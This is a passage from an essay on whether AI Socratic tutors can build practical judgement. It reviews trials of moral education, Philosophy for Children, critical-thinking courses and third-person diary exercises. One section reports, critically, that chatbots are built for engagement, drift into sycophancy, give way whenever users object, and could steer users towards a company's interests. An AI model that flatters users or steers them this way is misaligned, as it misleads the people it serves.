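These studies mostly involve formulas, movements and facts, which have right answers. Ruth's problem has no right answer, so applying the results to judgement is a guess, though a plausible one. The studies also show only that easy practice teaches less. The further claim that people will lose judgement they already have needs a separate argument. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) discusses the fear that people who hand over moral and practical reasoning will lose the ability through lack of practice. The Bjorks' theory of memory suggests that such losses would vary. They distinguish how easily someone can recall something now from how deeply it is embedded, and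 hold that deeply embedded knowledge fades more slowly and comes back faster with practice. If judgement works the same way, a 50-year-old who leans on a chatbot for two years should regain any lost skill quickly. A 15-year-old who does so may never build the skill.

The argument from effort applies most strongly to chatbots that give answers. A tutor that asks questions makes Ruth produce her own, as the Bjorks recommend. But the tutor still does part of the work, because it decides what to ask. When her colleague takes credit for her project, she will have to think of asking what she doesn't know without being prompted, and her sessions may have given her no practice at that.

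Researchers who build teaching software use the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of deciding how much help to give. Too much help leaves the learner with nothing to do, and too little leaves her stuck. The Bjorks also accept that a difficulty is desirable only if the learner has the background to overcome it. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes the problem as a central dispute between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery, and proposes to settle it by finding the best level of help for a given goal and state of knowledge. That is hard enough even in algebra, where software can at least detect which steps a pupil gets wrong. For judgement, a sensible plan would be to ask Ruth detailed questions at first, later ask only "What should you be asking yourself here?", and eventually say nothing until she has finished.

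Defenders of offloading reply that nobody has to be good at everything. Erler and Müller imagine Theodore, who wants to save for retirement but doesn't want to learn about investing. He can reasonably leave most of the investing decisions to an adviser and spend the time on something he values more. Ruth could likewise let software look up the law on unwritten loans and use the evening to think about her brother. Erler and Müller don't extend this to serious moral choices. They think someone who always defers to an adviser, and can only repeat its reasons, has failed to develop an important part of himself.

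They also consider the "extended mind" reply, which says that a device someone always carries and automatically trusts becomes part of that person's mind, so Theodore himself is reasoning when his device reasons. They note that this depends on a controversial theory. It would also make dependence impossible to criticise, since the more automatically Theodore obeyed the device, the more its reasoning would count as his own.

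The reply about freeing attention works well where Ruth can separate routine work from judgement, but often she can't. For example, summarising two years of her brother's messages looks routine, yet whoever writes the summary has to decide which messages were evasive and which were just short.

### Whether wisdom needs a life behind it

Aristotle observes that young people can be excellent mathematicians, but that people don't expect them to have practical wisdom, because the young lack the experience it depends on. If he is right, and if talking about decisions can't replace making them and living with the results, then a tutor can't make a 17-year-old wise.

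Johnson and colleagues offer some modern support, suggesting that people learn rules of thumb, such as "prioritise family relationships", mostly from experience, including from other people, while the ability to manage those rules is largely inborn. They present this only as a starting point and accept that upbringing and culture matter too. If they are roughly right, tutors have more chance of strengthening people's ability to manage the rules than of supplying them.

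But people often learn little from experience alone. The Bjorks point out that even a lifetime of trial and error doesn't teach people how they learn best. Ruth could have ten quarrels with her brother and conclude every time that he is selfish. Before the birthday, a tutor could have her write down what she expects him to say, and the next day have her compare it with what he said. She would still need the experience, but she would learn more from it.

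An AI can also make it harder to learn from experience. If it writes Ruth's message to her brother and he answers warmly, his reply is evidence of the AI's good judgement, but she may easily mistake it for evidence of her own.

### Whose questions are they?

Lara and Deckers want a machine with no built-in moral outlook. But a tutor can ask only a few of the thousands of possible questions, and its designer inevitably influences which ones. If it asks Ruth what she owes her brother, she will probably leave with a different plan than if it asks what he owes her. One of Lara and Deckers' sample questions is "Do you know that this is not a common value?" That question could push people toward the majority view even when the majority is wrong, and an opponent of slavery in 1800 would have heard it often.

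Other designs build in values more openly. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compares several personas for moral assistants and recommends making a "virtue exemplar" the default, with a weight of 60 per cent. Somebody has to decide which virtues it exemplifies. Even a tutor that taught only the habits of wise reasoning would not be neutral. Seeking compromise is one of those habits, but Ruth may be right to insist on the full $6,000.

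Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, worries about this kind of influence but sees questions as the remedy. He compares AI advice to "nudges", such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. Nudges leave every option open but exploit how people respond to the way a choice is presented. He fears that AI could nudge people in so much of life that their priorities would no longer be their own. Yet people who refuse all such help may find modern life too complicated to manage. He therefore wants AI that helps people inquire for themselves.

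Defenders of nudging say that some influence is inevitable, since every choice has to be presented somehow. Koralus replies that people also live in cities, and many old cities grew without a planner. He also says that for many choices, different wordings lead to much the same result. This is somewhat reassuring about how a tutor phrases its questions, but less so about which subjects it raises. If nobody mentions the brother's finances, Ruth may never think of them.

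Human teachers steer their pupils as well. *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025), a plan for testing a Socratic tutor, draws on a definition of teaching dialogue in which the teacher leads the student towards certain answers. Erler and Müller conclude that human and artificial advisers raise the same issues of autonomy. That seems right for a single conversation, but a pupil has many teachers, who disagree with one another, and a biased teacher reaches perhaps a hundred pupils a year. A popular AI tutor could steer millions of people in the same direction, and they would not notice the bias by comparing their conversations with those of other users.

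### Why a company might prefer to please

Tutors also have to be commercially viable. A company that earns more when people use its chatbot more will be tempted to soften the tutor's questions or drop them, because being questioned is often unpleasant and a successful tutor makes itself less necessary. Tay, Vold and Anderson, in *Psychological Sciences researcher*, say that today's chatbots are already built to keep people engaged, and that training on users' feedback encourages sycophancy, which other researchers have measured directly. They write that a chatbot asked how to apologise for forgetting a friend's birthday will produce a polished apology without asking why the user forgot. Erler and Müller add that a company could steer users towards choices that benefit the company or its partners.

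The strength of this argument depends on how the company earns its money. If it sells advertising, it earns more when people spend more time with the tutor. If it charges a flat monthly fee, each extra conversation costs it money, so it mainly wants customers to renew. They may renew even if the tutor is demanding, since people pay for demanding piano teachers and personal trainers. OpenAI released its study mode even though that mode makes the product less convenient.

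But judgement is much harder to check than piano playing, where a teacher's customers can hear whether they are improving. People are also bad at telling what has helped them learn. In one of the Bjorks' examples, people learned to recognise 12 painters' styles better when the paintings were mixed together, yet most believed they had learned more from seeing one painter at a time. So a well-meaning company could ask its users which version of a tutor helped them more, believe their answers, and release the worse one.

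### Does the tutor have to be wise?

It seems natural that only a wise teacher can teach wisdom. If that is true and AI isn't wise, AI tutors can't teach wisdom.

Johnson and colleagues think that AI lacks wisdom. They say that current models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and are poor judges of their own abilities. Training is part of the problem because it usually rewards a model's answers, not the reasoning behind them, so a model could learn to give wise advice without reasoning as a wise person does. In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems* (2026), Johnson compares AI to a child genius who still needs wise human parents. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) likewise says that AI agents do not yet look for evidence against their own beliefs, and generally cannot correct their mistakes without outside feedback. It cites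 research from 2023 for the claim about mistakes. That claim is already out of date for mathematics and programming, but it may hold for longer in family quarrels, where nobody can check the answer.

Still, people can learn wisdom from things that have none. The diary exercise that Grossmann and colleagues tested, for example, was just an instruction to write about oneself in the third person. Lara and Deckers go further than Johnson and colleagues and doubt that a computer could ever make a real moral judgement, because it lacks the emotional sensitivity to notice an unexpected fact that matters morally. But they think it could still help people develop their own ideas, as Socrates claimed to do when he called himself a midwife.

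A tutor could also base its questions on Johnson and colleagues' account of how wise people manage their rules of thumb. The mother in their example would think again about recommending a compromise if one child were exploiting the other. A tutor could ask Ruth what she still needs to find out, which of her usual rules fits this case, and what would show her that she had picked the wrong one, though she could get the same three questions from a printed card.

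The card would fail Ruth if the questions were wrong for her situation. If her brother had threatened her, for example, asking her to see the loan from his side could push her towards giving in. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* recommends that an AI immediately stop challenging a user if it detects a risk to their safety, and to detect one it has to pay attention to the particular case. A tutor therefore needs some of the judgement it is trying to teach, so that it can notice what Ruth has left out and when to stop asking questions. It needs less than an adviser does, because it doesn't have to be right about what she should do.

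### What each side should expect to see

Both sides can accept that people write better messages while using the AI, so this result can't show which side is right. They should expect different results elsewhere.

| Where to look | If tutors build judgement | If tutors weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| New problems, weeks later, without AI | Users do better than similar people who never had the tutor | Users do worse than those people, or give up sooner |
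| The same model, set either to question or to answer | People it questioned do better alone, even if they did worse during the sessions | People it questioned do no better alone than people it gave answers to |
| Questions people think of themselves | Users list more things to find out before deciding | Users answer good questions well but think of fewer |
| Months of use | Users need fewer prompts | Users turn to the AI sooner and over smaller matters |
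| Behaviour in real disagreements | Friends and relatives notice a change | Users write more wisely but behave as before, or worse |
| Tutors that favour different values | Users' conclusions still follow their own values | Users drift towards the values of whichever tutor they had |
| Versions that users prefer | Users come to prefer the version that teaches them more | Users prefer the version that flatters them, and companies supply it |

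A Socratic tutor takes over the work of asking questions, so the most revealing test of it is probably the questions people think of themselves. If judgement fades and recovers as the Bjorks think memory does, the same tutor could be harmless for adults but harmful for teenagers, and a trial that recruited only one group would miss the difference.

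## School trials of character education and philosophy lessons

Schools were trying to improve children's judgement and conduct long before AI tutors existed, and researchers have run hundreds of studies of their programmes. These studies give a rough idea of how large an effect an AI tutor might have, and show how often a promising early result shrinks when researchers repeat the experiment in more schools.

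Effects often shrink like this in education research. *Neglect of publication bias compromises meta-analyses of educational research* compares an average effect size of 0.40 across 800 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, with an average of 0.06 in large trials of the most promising methods. The funders of those trials required publication whatever the result. An effect of 0.40 puts the average taught pupil ahead of about 66 per cent of untaught pupils, while an effect of 0.06 puts that pupil ahead of about 52 per cent.

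Publication bias probably explains part of the difference, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that found an effect. The bias is worse with small studies. With 20 pupils in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If only the successful studies are published, the small ones will report large effects even for a method that does almost nothing.

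### What reviews of moral teaching found

*A comprehensive meta-analysis of character education programs* (Brown, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) pooled 214 studies with 307,512 participants and found an average effect of 0.24, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.28. Every study had a control group, though not necessarily a randomised one. The paper also found signs of publication bias. Correcting for it lowered the average, which remained positive and statistically significant. The programmes therefore probably do some good, but less than 0.24 suggests.

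Brown and colleagues included nearly any programme meant to help pupils develop well, so their average only partly reflects judgement. Kohlberg's moral dilemma discussion, one of three programmes that did better than average in several studies, is closer to what an AI tutor does. Pupils argue about hard cases, such as whether a man may steal a drug his dying wife needs, and must give their reasons.

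*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes an older review of this kind of teaching. Programmes in which people discussed dilemmas with their peers, or reflected on themselves, had effects of 0.36 to 0.41, compared with 0.09 for programmes that taught academic content such as law. Longer programmes, up to about 12 weeks, worked better than those of three weeks or less. Brown and colleagues found larger effects for single sessions, but few studies had tested these, and pupils tested soon after a lesson may simply remember it.

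Basarkod, Cahill and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable estimate in *Education is Effective in Improving Students' Ethical and Moral Outcomes*, a review of 66 randomised trials with 9,978 students from primary school to university. The average effect was 0.54 in the 45 trials that compared ethics teaching with a control group.

That figure combines four outcomes. Moral sensitivity means noticing that a situation raises a moral question, as when Ruth realises that a scene at the party would hurt her mother too. Moral judgement means giving good reasons for what to do. Moral motivation means wanting to do the right thing more than, for example, wanting to win. Character here means roughly the resolve to follow through. A course could average 0.54 by greatly improving students' judgement while leaving their resolve unchanged.

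The review has since grown to 92 trials with 12,693 students. Noetel and Basarkod (2026), in *Research shows ethics education teaches kids right from wrong*, report gains in sensitivity, judgement and motivation, with meaningful positive effects in four trials out of five. They don't list a gain in character, and they say the review did not measure children's long-term behaviour. They note that people who reason better about moral questions are more likely to help others and resist peer pressure. But kinder children may also take more interest in moral questions, so this link doesn't show that teaching moral reasoning changes behaviour.

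Some of the 0.54 may also come from familiarity, because students in the control groups had no ethics lessons and probably had less idea of what a good answer on an ethics test looks like. Comparing two kinds of ethics lesson largely avoids this problem, and Basarkod and colleagues had 38 such trials. Students learned more from courses that included discussion than from those that relied on lectures or reading. According to CathNews, courses of lectures or reading alone "did not show clear evidence of effectiveness", so a small benefit is still possible.

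### Why the US federal trial found nothing

The Institute of Education Sciences' *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (2010) reports a much larger test of seven programmes. According to The Falcon Project (2012), a blog that reposted the official announcement, the evaluators followed 6,660 children at 84 schools from third to fifth grade (roughly ages 8 to 11). Children in the programme schools ended up no different from the others in social and emotional competence, behaviour, academic performance or their view of the school.

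Education Week (2010) reports that the evaluators used 20 indicators and found no overall improvement. Teachers in the programme schools reported more support from their students in the first two years, but this difference had faded by the third. With 20 indicators and a 5 per cent significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one apparent success. Some advocates objected that three years was too short for results that develop slowly, which may be true, but the one early difference shrank over time.

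The result was much weaker than the reviews would suggest, mainly because the comparison schools were doing similar work. A second Education Week article says that 86 to 90 per cent of teachers in those schools already used classroom activities aimed at goals such as character education, tolerance or preventing violence. Teachers in the programme schools did more of this, so the trial could measure only the effect of the extra activities.

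Suppose a full programme has an effect of 0.24 compared with no character teaching, and ordinary lessons already achieve three quarters of that. The trial would then have to detect a difference of 0.06. By the formula given earlier, doing so reliably would require about 4,400 pupils in each group, before allowing for similarities between classmates, but the trial had 6,660 pupils in total.

The evaluators also looked at children's general behaviour over three years, which is harder to change than their answers to questions like those practised in class. A government evaluation of this size is usually published whatever the results.

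The same dilution will affect trials of AI tutors. Ruth can already discuss the loan with a friend or an ordinary chatbot, so a tutor will help her only as far as it adds to what they offer.

### What happens in a philosophy lesson

Philosophy for Children is the closest school equivalent of a Socratic tutor that researchers have tested on a large scale. Matthew Lipman, an American professor, developed it in New Jersey in 1970, and schools in about 60 countries have since adopted some version of it. In England, the charity SAPERE trains the teachers. Gorard, Siddiqui and See (2015), in *Philosophy for Children*, describe the ten stages of a SAPERE lesson.

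The class sits in a circle, agrees on rules for behaviour, and then hears a story or watches a short film chosen to raise a big question, such as one about a girl who lies to protect a friend. The pupils think in silence for a minute, then share their thoughts in pairs. Small groups then write questions that need a reasoned answer, such as whether a lie can be kind. The pupils present their questions, discuss how they connect, and vote for one.

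After some first thoughts, pupils begin the main discussion, in which they can agree or disagree with each other but have to give reasons. The teacher makes sure quiet children get a turn, asks for evidence or counterexamples, and checks whether someone means "all" or only "most". She is also supposed to show that she will change her mind when she hears a good argument. At the end, each pupil gives a last thought, which nobody may contradict, and the class reviews how the discussion went.

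The lesson therefore gives pupils practice in several habits of wise reasoning. They also think up the question, which a Socratic tutor usually does for them.

### From a large effect to none

Early studies were very promising. In Lipman's experiment, 20 pupils had philosophy lessons twice a week for nine weeks, while 20 others had social studies. The philosophy group gained more in logical reasoning and reading, and the reading advantage reportedly lasted two and a half years. But Lipman taught the lessons himself. Some later studies used a reasoning test that he and his institute had commissioned to measure what the course taught, so the test favoured pupils who had taken the course.

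Keith Topping and Steve Trickey gave pupils in Dundee an hour of philosophical discussion a week for 16 months. They found an effect size of 0.7 on the Cognitive Abilities Test, a commercial reasoning test, and the advantage was still there two years later. They had complete data for only 115 of the 177 pupils they started with.

The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that pays for trials in schools, then funded a larger test. Gorard and colleagues randomly assigned 22 primary schools to start philosophy lessons in early 2013 and 26 to wait. The 48 schools had 3,159 pupils in the two year groups tested, aged 8 to 10 at the start. Most of the 22 schools held one lesson a week, usually in place of a literacy lesson. The reading, writing and maths results cover only 1,529 pupils because they come from national tests that only the older year group took.

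| Test | Effect, all pupils | Effect, pupils eligible for free school meals |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Maths | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Writing | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Cognitive Abilities Test | 0.07 | −0.02 |

The foundation described the reading and maths results as two months' extra progress. The effect on the reasoning test was a tenth of what Topping and Trickey had found in Dundee. Poorer pupils gained most in the national tests and nothing in reasoning, which is hard to explain.

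The evaluators' results tables include no significance tests, though Gorard and colleagues wrote that the reading and maths results were "unlikely to be due to chance". By a rough calculation, an effect of 0.12 is compatible with true values from 0.02 to 0.22 if all 1,529 pupils are treated as independent. But the evaluators assigned whole schools, with about 32 of these pupils in each. If schoolmates' scores have a correlation of just 0.05, the range widens to between −0.04 and 0.28, which includes zero.

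Pupils in the comparison schools also started 0.16 standard deviations ahead in reading. They finished 0.04 ahead, and the reported effect is this narrowing of the gap. A group that starts behind by chance tends to catch up somewhat anyway. The spread of the pupils' gains implies a correlation of about 0.6 between their earlier and later reading scores, so the gap would probably have shrunk to about 0.10 without the philosophy lessons. That shrinkage accounts for roughly half of the effect.

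Adam Piovarchy went further, saying the trial probably wasn't properly randomised, in a comment on *Philosophy for Kids Is not Math for Kids or Reading for Kids*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. The evaluators say they used random numbers, with colleagues as witnesses, so an unlucky draw seems the more likely explanation.

The Education Endowment Foundation paid for a second trial, with 75 schools in the programme and 123 in the comparison group. *Evaluation of philosophy for children* (Lord, Dirie and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence of gains in reading or maths among pupils overall or poorer pupils. The foundation gave this result its highest security rating and said it had no plans for another trial.

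After two years, 35 of the 75 schools were not teaching the programme at the expected level, and six of those had never taught it. If the lessons had an effect of 0.10 where schools taught them properly and none elsewhere, the average effect would be only about 0.05, which even a large trial could miss. The lessons may therefore work when taught properly, but a head teacher deciding whether to buy the programme would still want to know that nearly half the schools did not manage this.

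### Were reading and maths the wrong outcomes?

Many philosophers thought the trials had measured the wrong thing. Rollo Burgess, whose daughters had philosophy lessons at their London school, asked in another comment on the Daily Nous article why anyone would expect the lessons to improve children's maths. His nine-year-old had recently discussed whether it is ever right to lie. A maths test would not show whether that discussion did her any good.

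Reading and maths tests are useful because every pupil takes them and a child can't get a better mark by guessing what the researchers hope to see. But the objection holds for wisdom, because a pupil could become much fairer in arguments without reading any better. The 2021 result therefore gives little evidence of whether the lessons improve judgement.

The evidence on other outcomes is weak. *Non-cognitive impacts of philosophy for children*, a report by Siddiqui, Gorard and See for the Nuffield Foundation, compared over 1,000 pupils who had philosophy lessons with more than 1,600 similar pupils from a different trial. Pupils were not randomly assigned to the two groups. They answered questionnaires on topics such as confidence, relationships and how they deal with opinions unlike their own. The philosophy pupils improved slightly more, but the lessons seemed to explain little of the difference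 once the researchers adjusted for pupils' backgrounds and initial answers.

Lord and colleagues used randomised groups, but they measured social and communication skills with only two survey statements. Pupils rated how well they explain their ideas and whether they can work with people who disagree with them. The evaluators found no significant improvement. As with humility questionnaires, successful lessons could even lower a child's score, if a year of hearing good objections made her less sure of her explanations.

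Teachers were far more positive. In the 2021 trial, 96 per cent of those in the programme thought pupils had become more respectful of others' opinions. They saw the children every day and could notice changes that a questionnaire might miss, but they had also put a lot of work into the lessons and knew their aims, which may have influenced their judgement.

Emma Worley, another commenter, described a small study by the Philosophy Foundation and King's College London that counted how often pupils successfully used thinking skills during discussions. Over 12 weeks, the count rose by 26 per cent in classes that had only philosophy lessons and by 63 per cent in classes where the teacher also taught the skills explicitly. Pupils were counted during lessons, with a teacher prompting them, so both results are more like Ruth's score with the chatbot open than her score without it.

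A better trial would record pupils settling a real disagreement some months after the lessons, with no teacher leading them, and have raters score the recordings without knowing who had taken philosophy. Neither large English trial did this, so after trials in 246 schools it is still unclear whether philosophy lessons make children wiser.

### What carries over to AI tutors

The most useful lesson for AI tutors is to expect small effects. If a year of weekly lessons with a trained teacher has an effect of between 0 and about 0.2 on most outcomes, a few weeks with a chatbot will probably not do much better. A trial would need 1,600 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.1 reliably. If a trial of an AI tutor with 60 people in each group reports an effect of 0.5, readers should be as cautious about it as about the Dundee result.

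AI could help with delivery, because software doesn't need two days of training and won't stop delivering the programme when a new head teacher arrives. But people can choose not to use it. Pupils had philosophy because it was on the timetable, while Ruth can switch study mode off in the middle of a question. Researchers should therefore count everyone they assigned to the tutor, including those who gave up after a week, as Gorard and colleagues did with pupils who had changed schools. Cost matters less, because the philosophy lessons cost only about £16 per pupil per year.

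The advantage of discussion over lectures seems to favour a tutor that converses, but it may depend on practice with real people. Students in a classroom talk with classmates who may disagree because their lives are different, and whom they will see again after the lesson. An AI can argue the brother's side to Ruth, but she knows that nobody in the conversation is actually offended. If practice with real people is what makes discussion work, an AI would do better to prepare Ruth for a conversation with a friend than to replace it.

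Role modelling is even harder to transfer to an AI tutor. Pupils see a teacher they know give up an opinion in front of 25 children, which takes some courage, whereas a chatbot loses nothing by admitting a mistake. Many chatbots also tend towards sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). If a chatbot gives way whenever Ruth objects, she learns that persistence wins arguments. To set a good example, it would have to hold its position against a bad objection and change it for a good one.

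Designers could easily copy one part of the lesson. Before asking Ruth anything, a tutor could have her write three questions about the loan and choose the one that matters most. She would then practise the step she will later have to do alone.

Most of this evidence comes from children, while many users of AI tutors are adults. In the older review of moral teaching, people aged 24 and over gained more than younger people. But those participants were also more likely to have volunteered, and volunteers may be the people most ready to learn from such lessons.

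## Trials of critical-thinking teaching and wisdom exercises

Researchers have tested critical-thinking courses far more often than philosophy lessons, with learners from primary school to adulthood. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami, Bernard and colleagues, 2015) pooled 341 of the better studies and found an average effect size of 0.30 on general tests of critical thinking. That puts the average taught student ahead of about 62 per cent of untaught ones. The studies date from before 2010, so none of the students had a chatbot.

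Results vary widely around that average. *Instructional Interventions Affecting Critical Thinking Skills and Dispositions*, an earlier review by the same group, drew 161 results from 117 studies and found an average effect of 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.61. If the results follow a bell curve, more than a quarter are below zero. Small samples explain some of this spread, but a university that introduces a critical-thinking course still can't count on a gain of 0.3.

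Weak research designs seem to explain only a little of the effect. Clearing House Unterricht's *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023), by a research group at the Technical University of Munich, gives Abrami and colleagues' average effect for each design: 0.39 in studies that tested a single group before and after the course, 0.33 in studies that compared groups without random assignment, and 0.30 in randomised experiments. Publication bias may explain more, because it affects randomised studies too.

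### Which courses worked, and on which tests

The Munich group's longer summary, *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023), gives the effects of different teaching methods on general critical thinking.

| What the teaching included | Effect size | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Solving realistic problems | 0.35 | 31 |
| Questions from the teacher | 0.38 | 19 |
| Guided discussion in small groups | 0.41 | 14 |
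| Guided discussion with the whole class | 0.42 | 16 |
| Role play | 0.61 | 5 |
| Realistic problems, dialogue and mentoring together | 0.57 | 19 |

These differences are only suggestive. The methods weren't randomly assigned to courses, so the courses with role play may have had keener teachers, and five studies is a very small sample. Still, an AI tutor could attempt everything in the table. For example, it could play Ruth's brother so that she could rehearse the conversation before the birthday.

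Courses did best when teachers explained general principles and then had students apply them to concrete topics. This suggests that a tutor should sometimes explain a principle, such as looking for evidence against one's own view, rather than only ask questions.

The summary also describes a study by Kaberman and Dori (2009) of more than 900 chemistry students in their last year of school. All took the same computer-based lessons, but some first learned a scheme for classifying questions and practised writing their own. In the final test, students wrote questions about topics such as a chocolate diet and a toxin in apple juice. The trained students were much better at asking complex questions. It seems that people can learn to think of good questions themselves. But the test measured exactly what the training had taught, so it doesn't show whether these students also ask better questions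 about their own lives.

Evidence on transfer is generally thin. In the studies that Abrami and colleagues pooled, students gained 0.57 standard deviations on tests of critical thinking in the subject they were studying, but only 0.30 on general tests. Practice seems to help most with problems like those practised, though the subject tests may also have matched the lessons more closely.

In *A Critical Analysis of Critical Thinking Interventions in Higher Education*, Schoute and Alexander reviewed 45 studies published between 2010 and 2023. They had hoped to pool the results, but too many papers left out the necessary details. Researchers also often defined critical thinking in one way and measured it in another. Schoute and Alexander point out that an accomplished nurse may think well about patients and still do badly on a general test. A general test alone could therefore miss a real improvement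 in nurses who had been trained, and a nursing test alone could not show whether they think better about anything else.

A whole degree seems to improve critical thinking more than a single course does. In *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?*, Huber and Kuncel (2016) estimate that students gain about 0.59 standard deviations over four years of university, with smaller gains in more recent studies. But students also mature during those years, and some would have improved without a degree.

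### Training scored on forecasts and decisions

A few studies have tested training in judgement itself. From 2011 to 2015 the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, took part in forecasting tournaments funded by US intelligence agencies. Volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events, such as a leader still being in office on a certain date. The team randomly assigned some of them to a training module of less than an hour, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for common biases.

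*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than those of untrained forecasters. A score of 0.30 would improve to about 0.27 or 0.28. The gain is small but impressive for an hour's work, because people can't improve a forecasting score by guessing what the researchers want to hear. The advantage appeared in all four years. The same lesson could help Ruth estimate how likely her brother is to repay her, by first asking how often people repay family loans that have no paperwork, but it would not help her decide whether to raise the subject at their mother's birthday.

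Other researchers have tried to reduce particular biases. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, gave people a single session on three biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes. People either watched an instructional video or played a computer game with practice and personal feedback. The games reduced bias by at least 32 per cent immediately and at least 24 per cent two months later. The videos reduced it by at least 19 per cent both times.

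People who take a bias test soon after a lesson on bias may be more on guard than they would be at work. To address this, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) hid the test in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Their 290 graduate students played the debiasing game on different dates, and all of them solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without being told that it was connected to the game. Students who had played the game before solving the case were less likely to choose the worse option, which people tend to choose when they look only for supporting evidence.

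Timetables rather than random assignment determined who played first, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The test was also a single case with a known better answer. The study is still among the best evidence that a short lesson can change how people decide when nothing reminds them of the lesson.

### Solomon's paradox

In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) describe a common habit of reasoning more wisely about other people's problems than about one's own. They name it after the biblical King Solomon, who gave other people famously good advice but managed his own life badly. They asked 104 students to imagine either that their partner had admitted cheating on them or that their best friend's partner had cheated on the friend. The students then rated how much more they would need to know, how far they had considered other people's perspectives and how important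 it was to seek a compromise. They also listed the ways things could turn out. Those who thought about a friend scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher.

Grossmann and Kross think people reason better about a friend's problem because they are less caught up in it. Or people may find compromise more attractive when somebody else has to live with it. In a second experiment, putting the relationship's well-being above one's own interests counted as wise on one question, but someone whose partner has cheated may have good reasons not to do that.

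If distance helps, people should reason better about their own problems when they step back from them. In the second experiment, 120 students thought about a betrayal either in the first person, as "I", or in the third person, using names and "he" or "she". In the third person, Ruth would ask herself, "Why is Ruth so angry about those beach photos?" Among students who imagined their own partner cheating, using the third person raised scores by about 0.7 standard deviations, almost to the level of those thinking about a friend. Frank and MacDonald (2018) rechecked the calculations with the original researchers' help and reproduced the main result.

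A third experiment recruited 469 adults online, using a betrayal by a friend or relative as the problem to reason about. The exercise helped again, but only by about a third of a standard deviation. People aged 60 to 80 reasoned no more wisely about their own problem than people aged 20 to 40, which doesn't fit well with the view that wisdom comes with experience.

The paradox is probably real but smaller than it first appeared. Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, pooled 20 samples from six studies and found an average gap of 0.32. The gap was 0.48 in samples of fewer than 100 people and 0.22 in larger ones. Publication bias would produce this pattern, but they had too few studies to test for it. The gap was also larger with questions like those in the original experiments (0.61) than with the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (0.23).

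Culture may matter too. Lin and colleagues describe a comparison in China in which the gap was 0.45 among people who thought of themselves as independent and 0.18 among those who thought of themselves mainly in terms of their relationships. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* suggests that this is because a friend's conflict feels more distant to people who clearly separate their own concerns from their friends'.

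Two earlier experiments in Kross and Grossmann's *Boosting wisdom* (2012) found that taking a distanced view can affect what people are willing to do. In one, people thought about their preferred candidate losing the 2008 US presidential election. Those who took a distanced view reasoned more wisely and were more willing to join a bipartisan group.

### Keeping a diary in the third person

Thinking for a minute about an imaginary betrayal is a single prompt, and its effect may not last. The diary trials described earlier tested whether repeated practice would carry over to new conflicts. In the first trial, people wrote about nine events on average over the four weeks. Grossmann and colleagues found that those who wrote in the third person reasoned more wisely about a new conflict a week after the diary ended than they had at the start. Scores hardly changed among those who wrote in the first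 person. A difference this large between the two groups' gains would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

But the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. The third-person group started slightly behind and finished slightly ahead, and either gap could easily be due to chance. Because it started behind, the group was likely to catch up somewhat anyway, as with reading scores in the first large English philosophy trial. That could account for perhaps a quarter of its extra gain.

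The second trial was larger and had a clearer result. For a week, 406 people kept an online diary, writing in the third person, in the first person, or with no instruction about pronouns. Scores rose in all three groups, but the third-person group gained about twice as much as each of the others and finished significantly ahead of both. Dropout was low and similar across groups, unlike in the first trial.

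The final gap was still small, at about 0.16 standard deviations when measured against the spread of scores on single themes, such as humility, and about 0.27 against the spread of people's average scores. The researchers also gave the final test only one day after the last diary entry. The gains were clearest in humility, considering other people's perspectives and looking for a resolution.

These results are more convincing than a higher score on a humility questionnaire, because few people would guess that an instruction about pronouns was meant to make them consider their opponent's point of view. In the first trial, nobody used the third person in the final test, so people reasoned more wisely without repeating the exercise. They wrote "we" more often relative to "I", but this accounted for only about 14 per cent of the improvement. The exercise also left people with warmer feelings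 towards those close to them during conflicts, according to a survey a month later.

All the participants lived in Canada or the United States. Grossmann and colleagues say that other teams need to repeat the experiments, and that the exercise may not help with financial or political decisions. Neither trial had a group that kept no diary, so the higher scores in all three groups of the second trial may come from a week of writing or from taking the test again.

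Keeping this diary is free and needs no AI. A trial of an AI tutor could include a group who only keep the diary, because a tutor that worked no better would be hard to justify.

### Does taught reasoning survive a chatbot?

In all of these trials, people reasoned without a chatbot. People who have learned to think carefully may stop doing so when ChatGPT can give them a finished answer in seconds. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues tested this in autumn 2025 with 1,053 first-year students of economics, management and finance at Bocconi University in Milan (*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, 2026). They randomly assigned 13 whole classes to training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT, both or neither.

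The training was a game of 12 two-choice questions about policies in an imaginary city, with worked examples and feedback. It taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each step should work, and say when their claim would be wrong. The other students answered the same questions without lessons or feedback. Everyone then wrote roughly 180 words of advice on how the university could get more alumni to notice and buy its branded merchandise.

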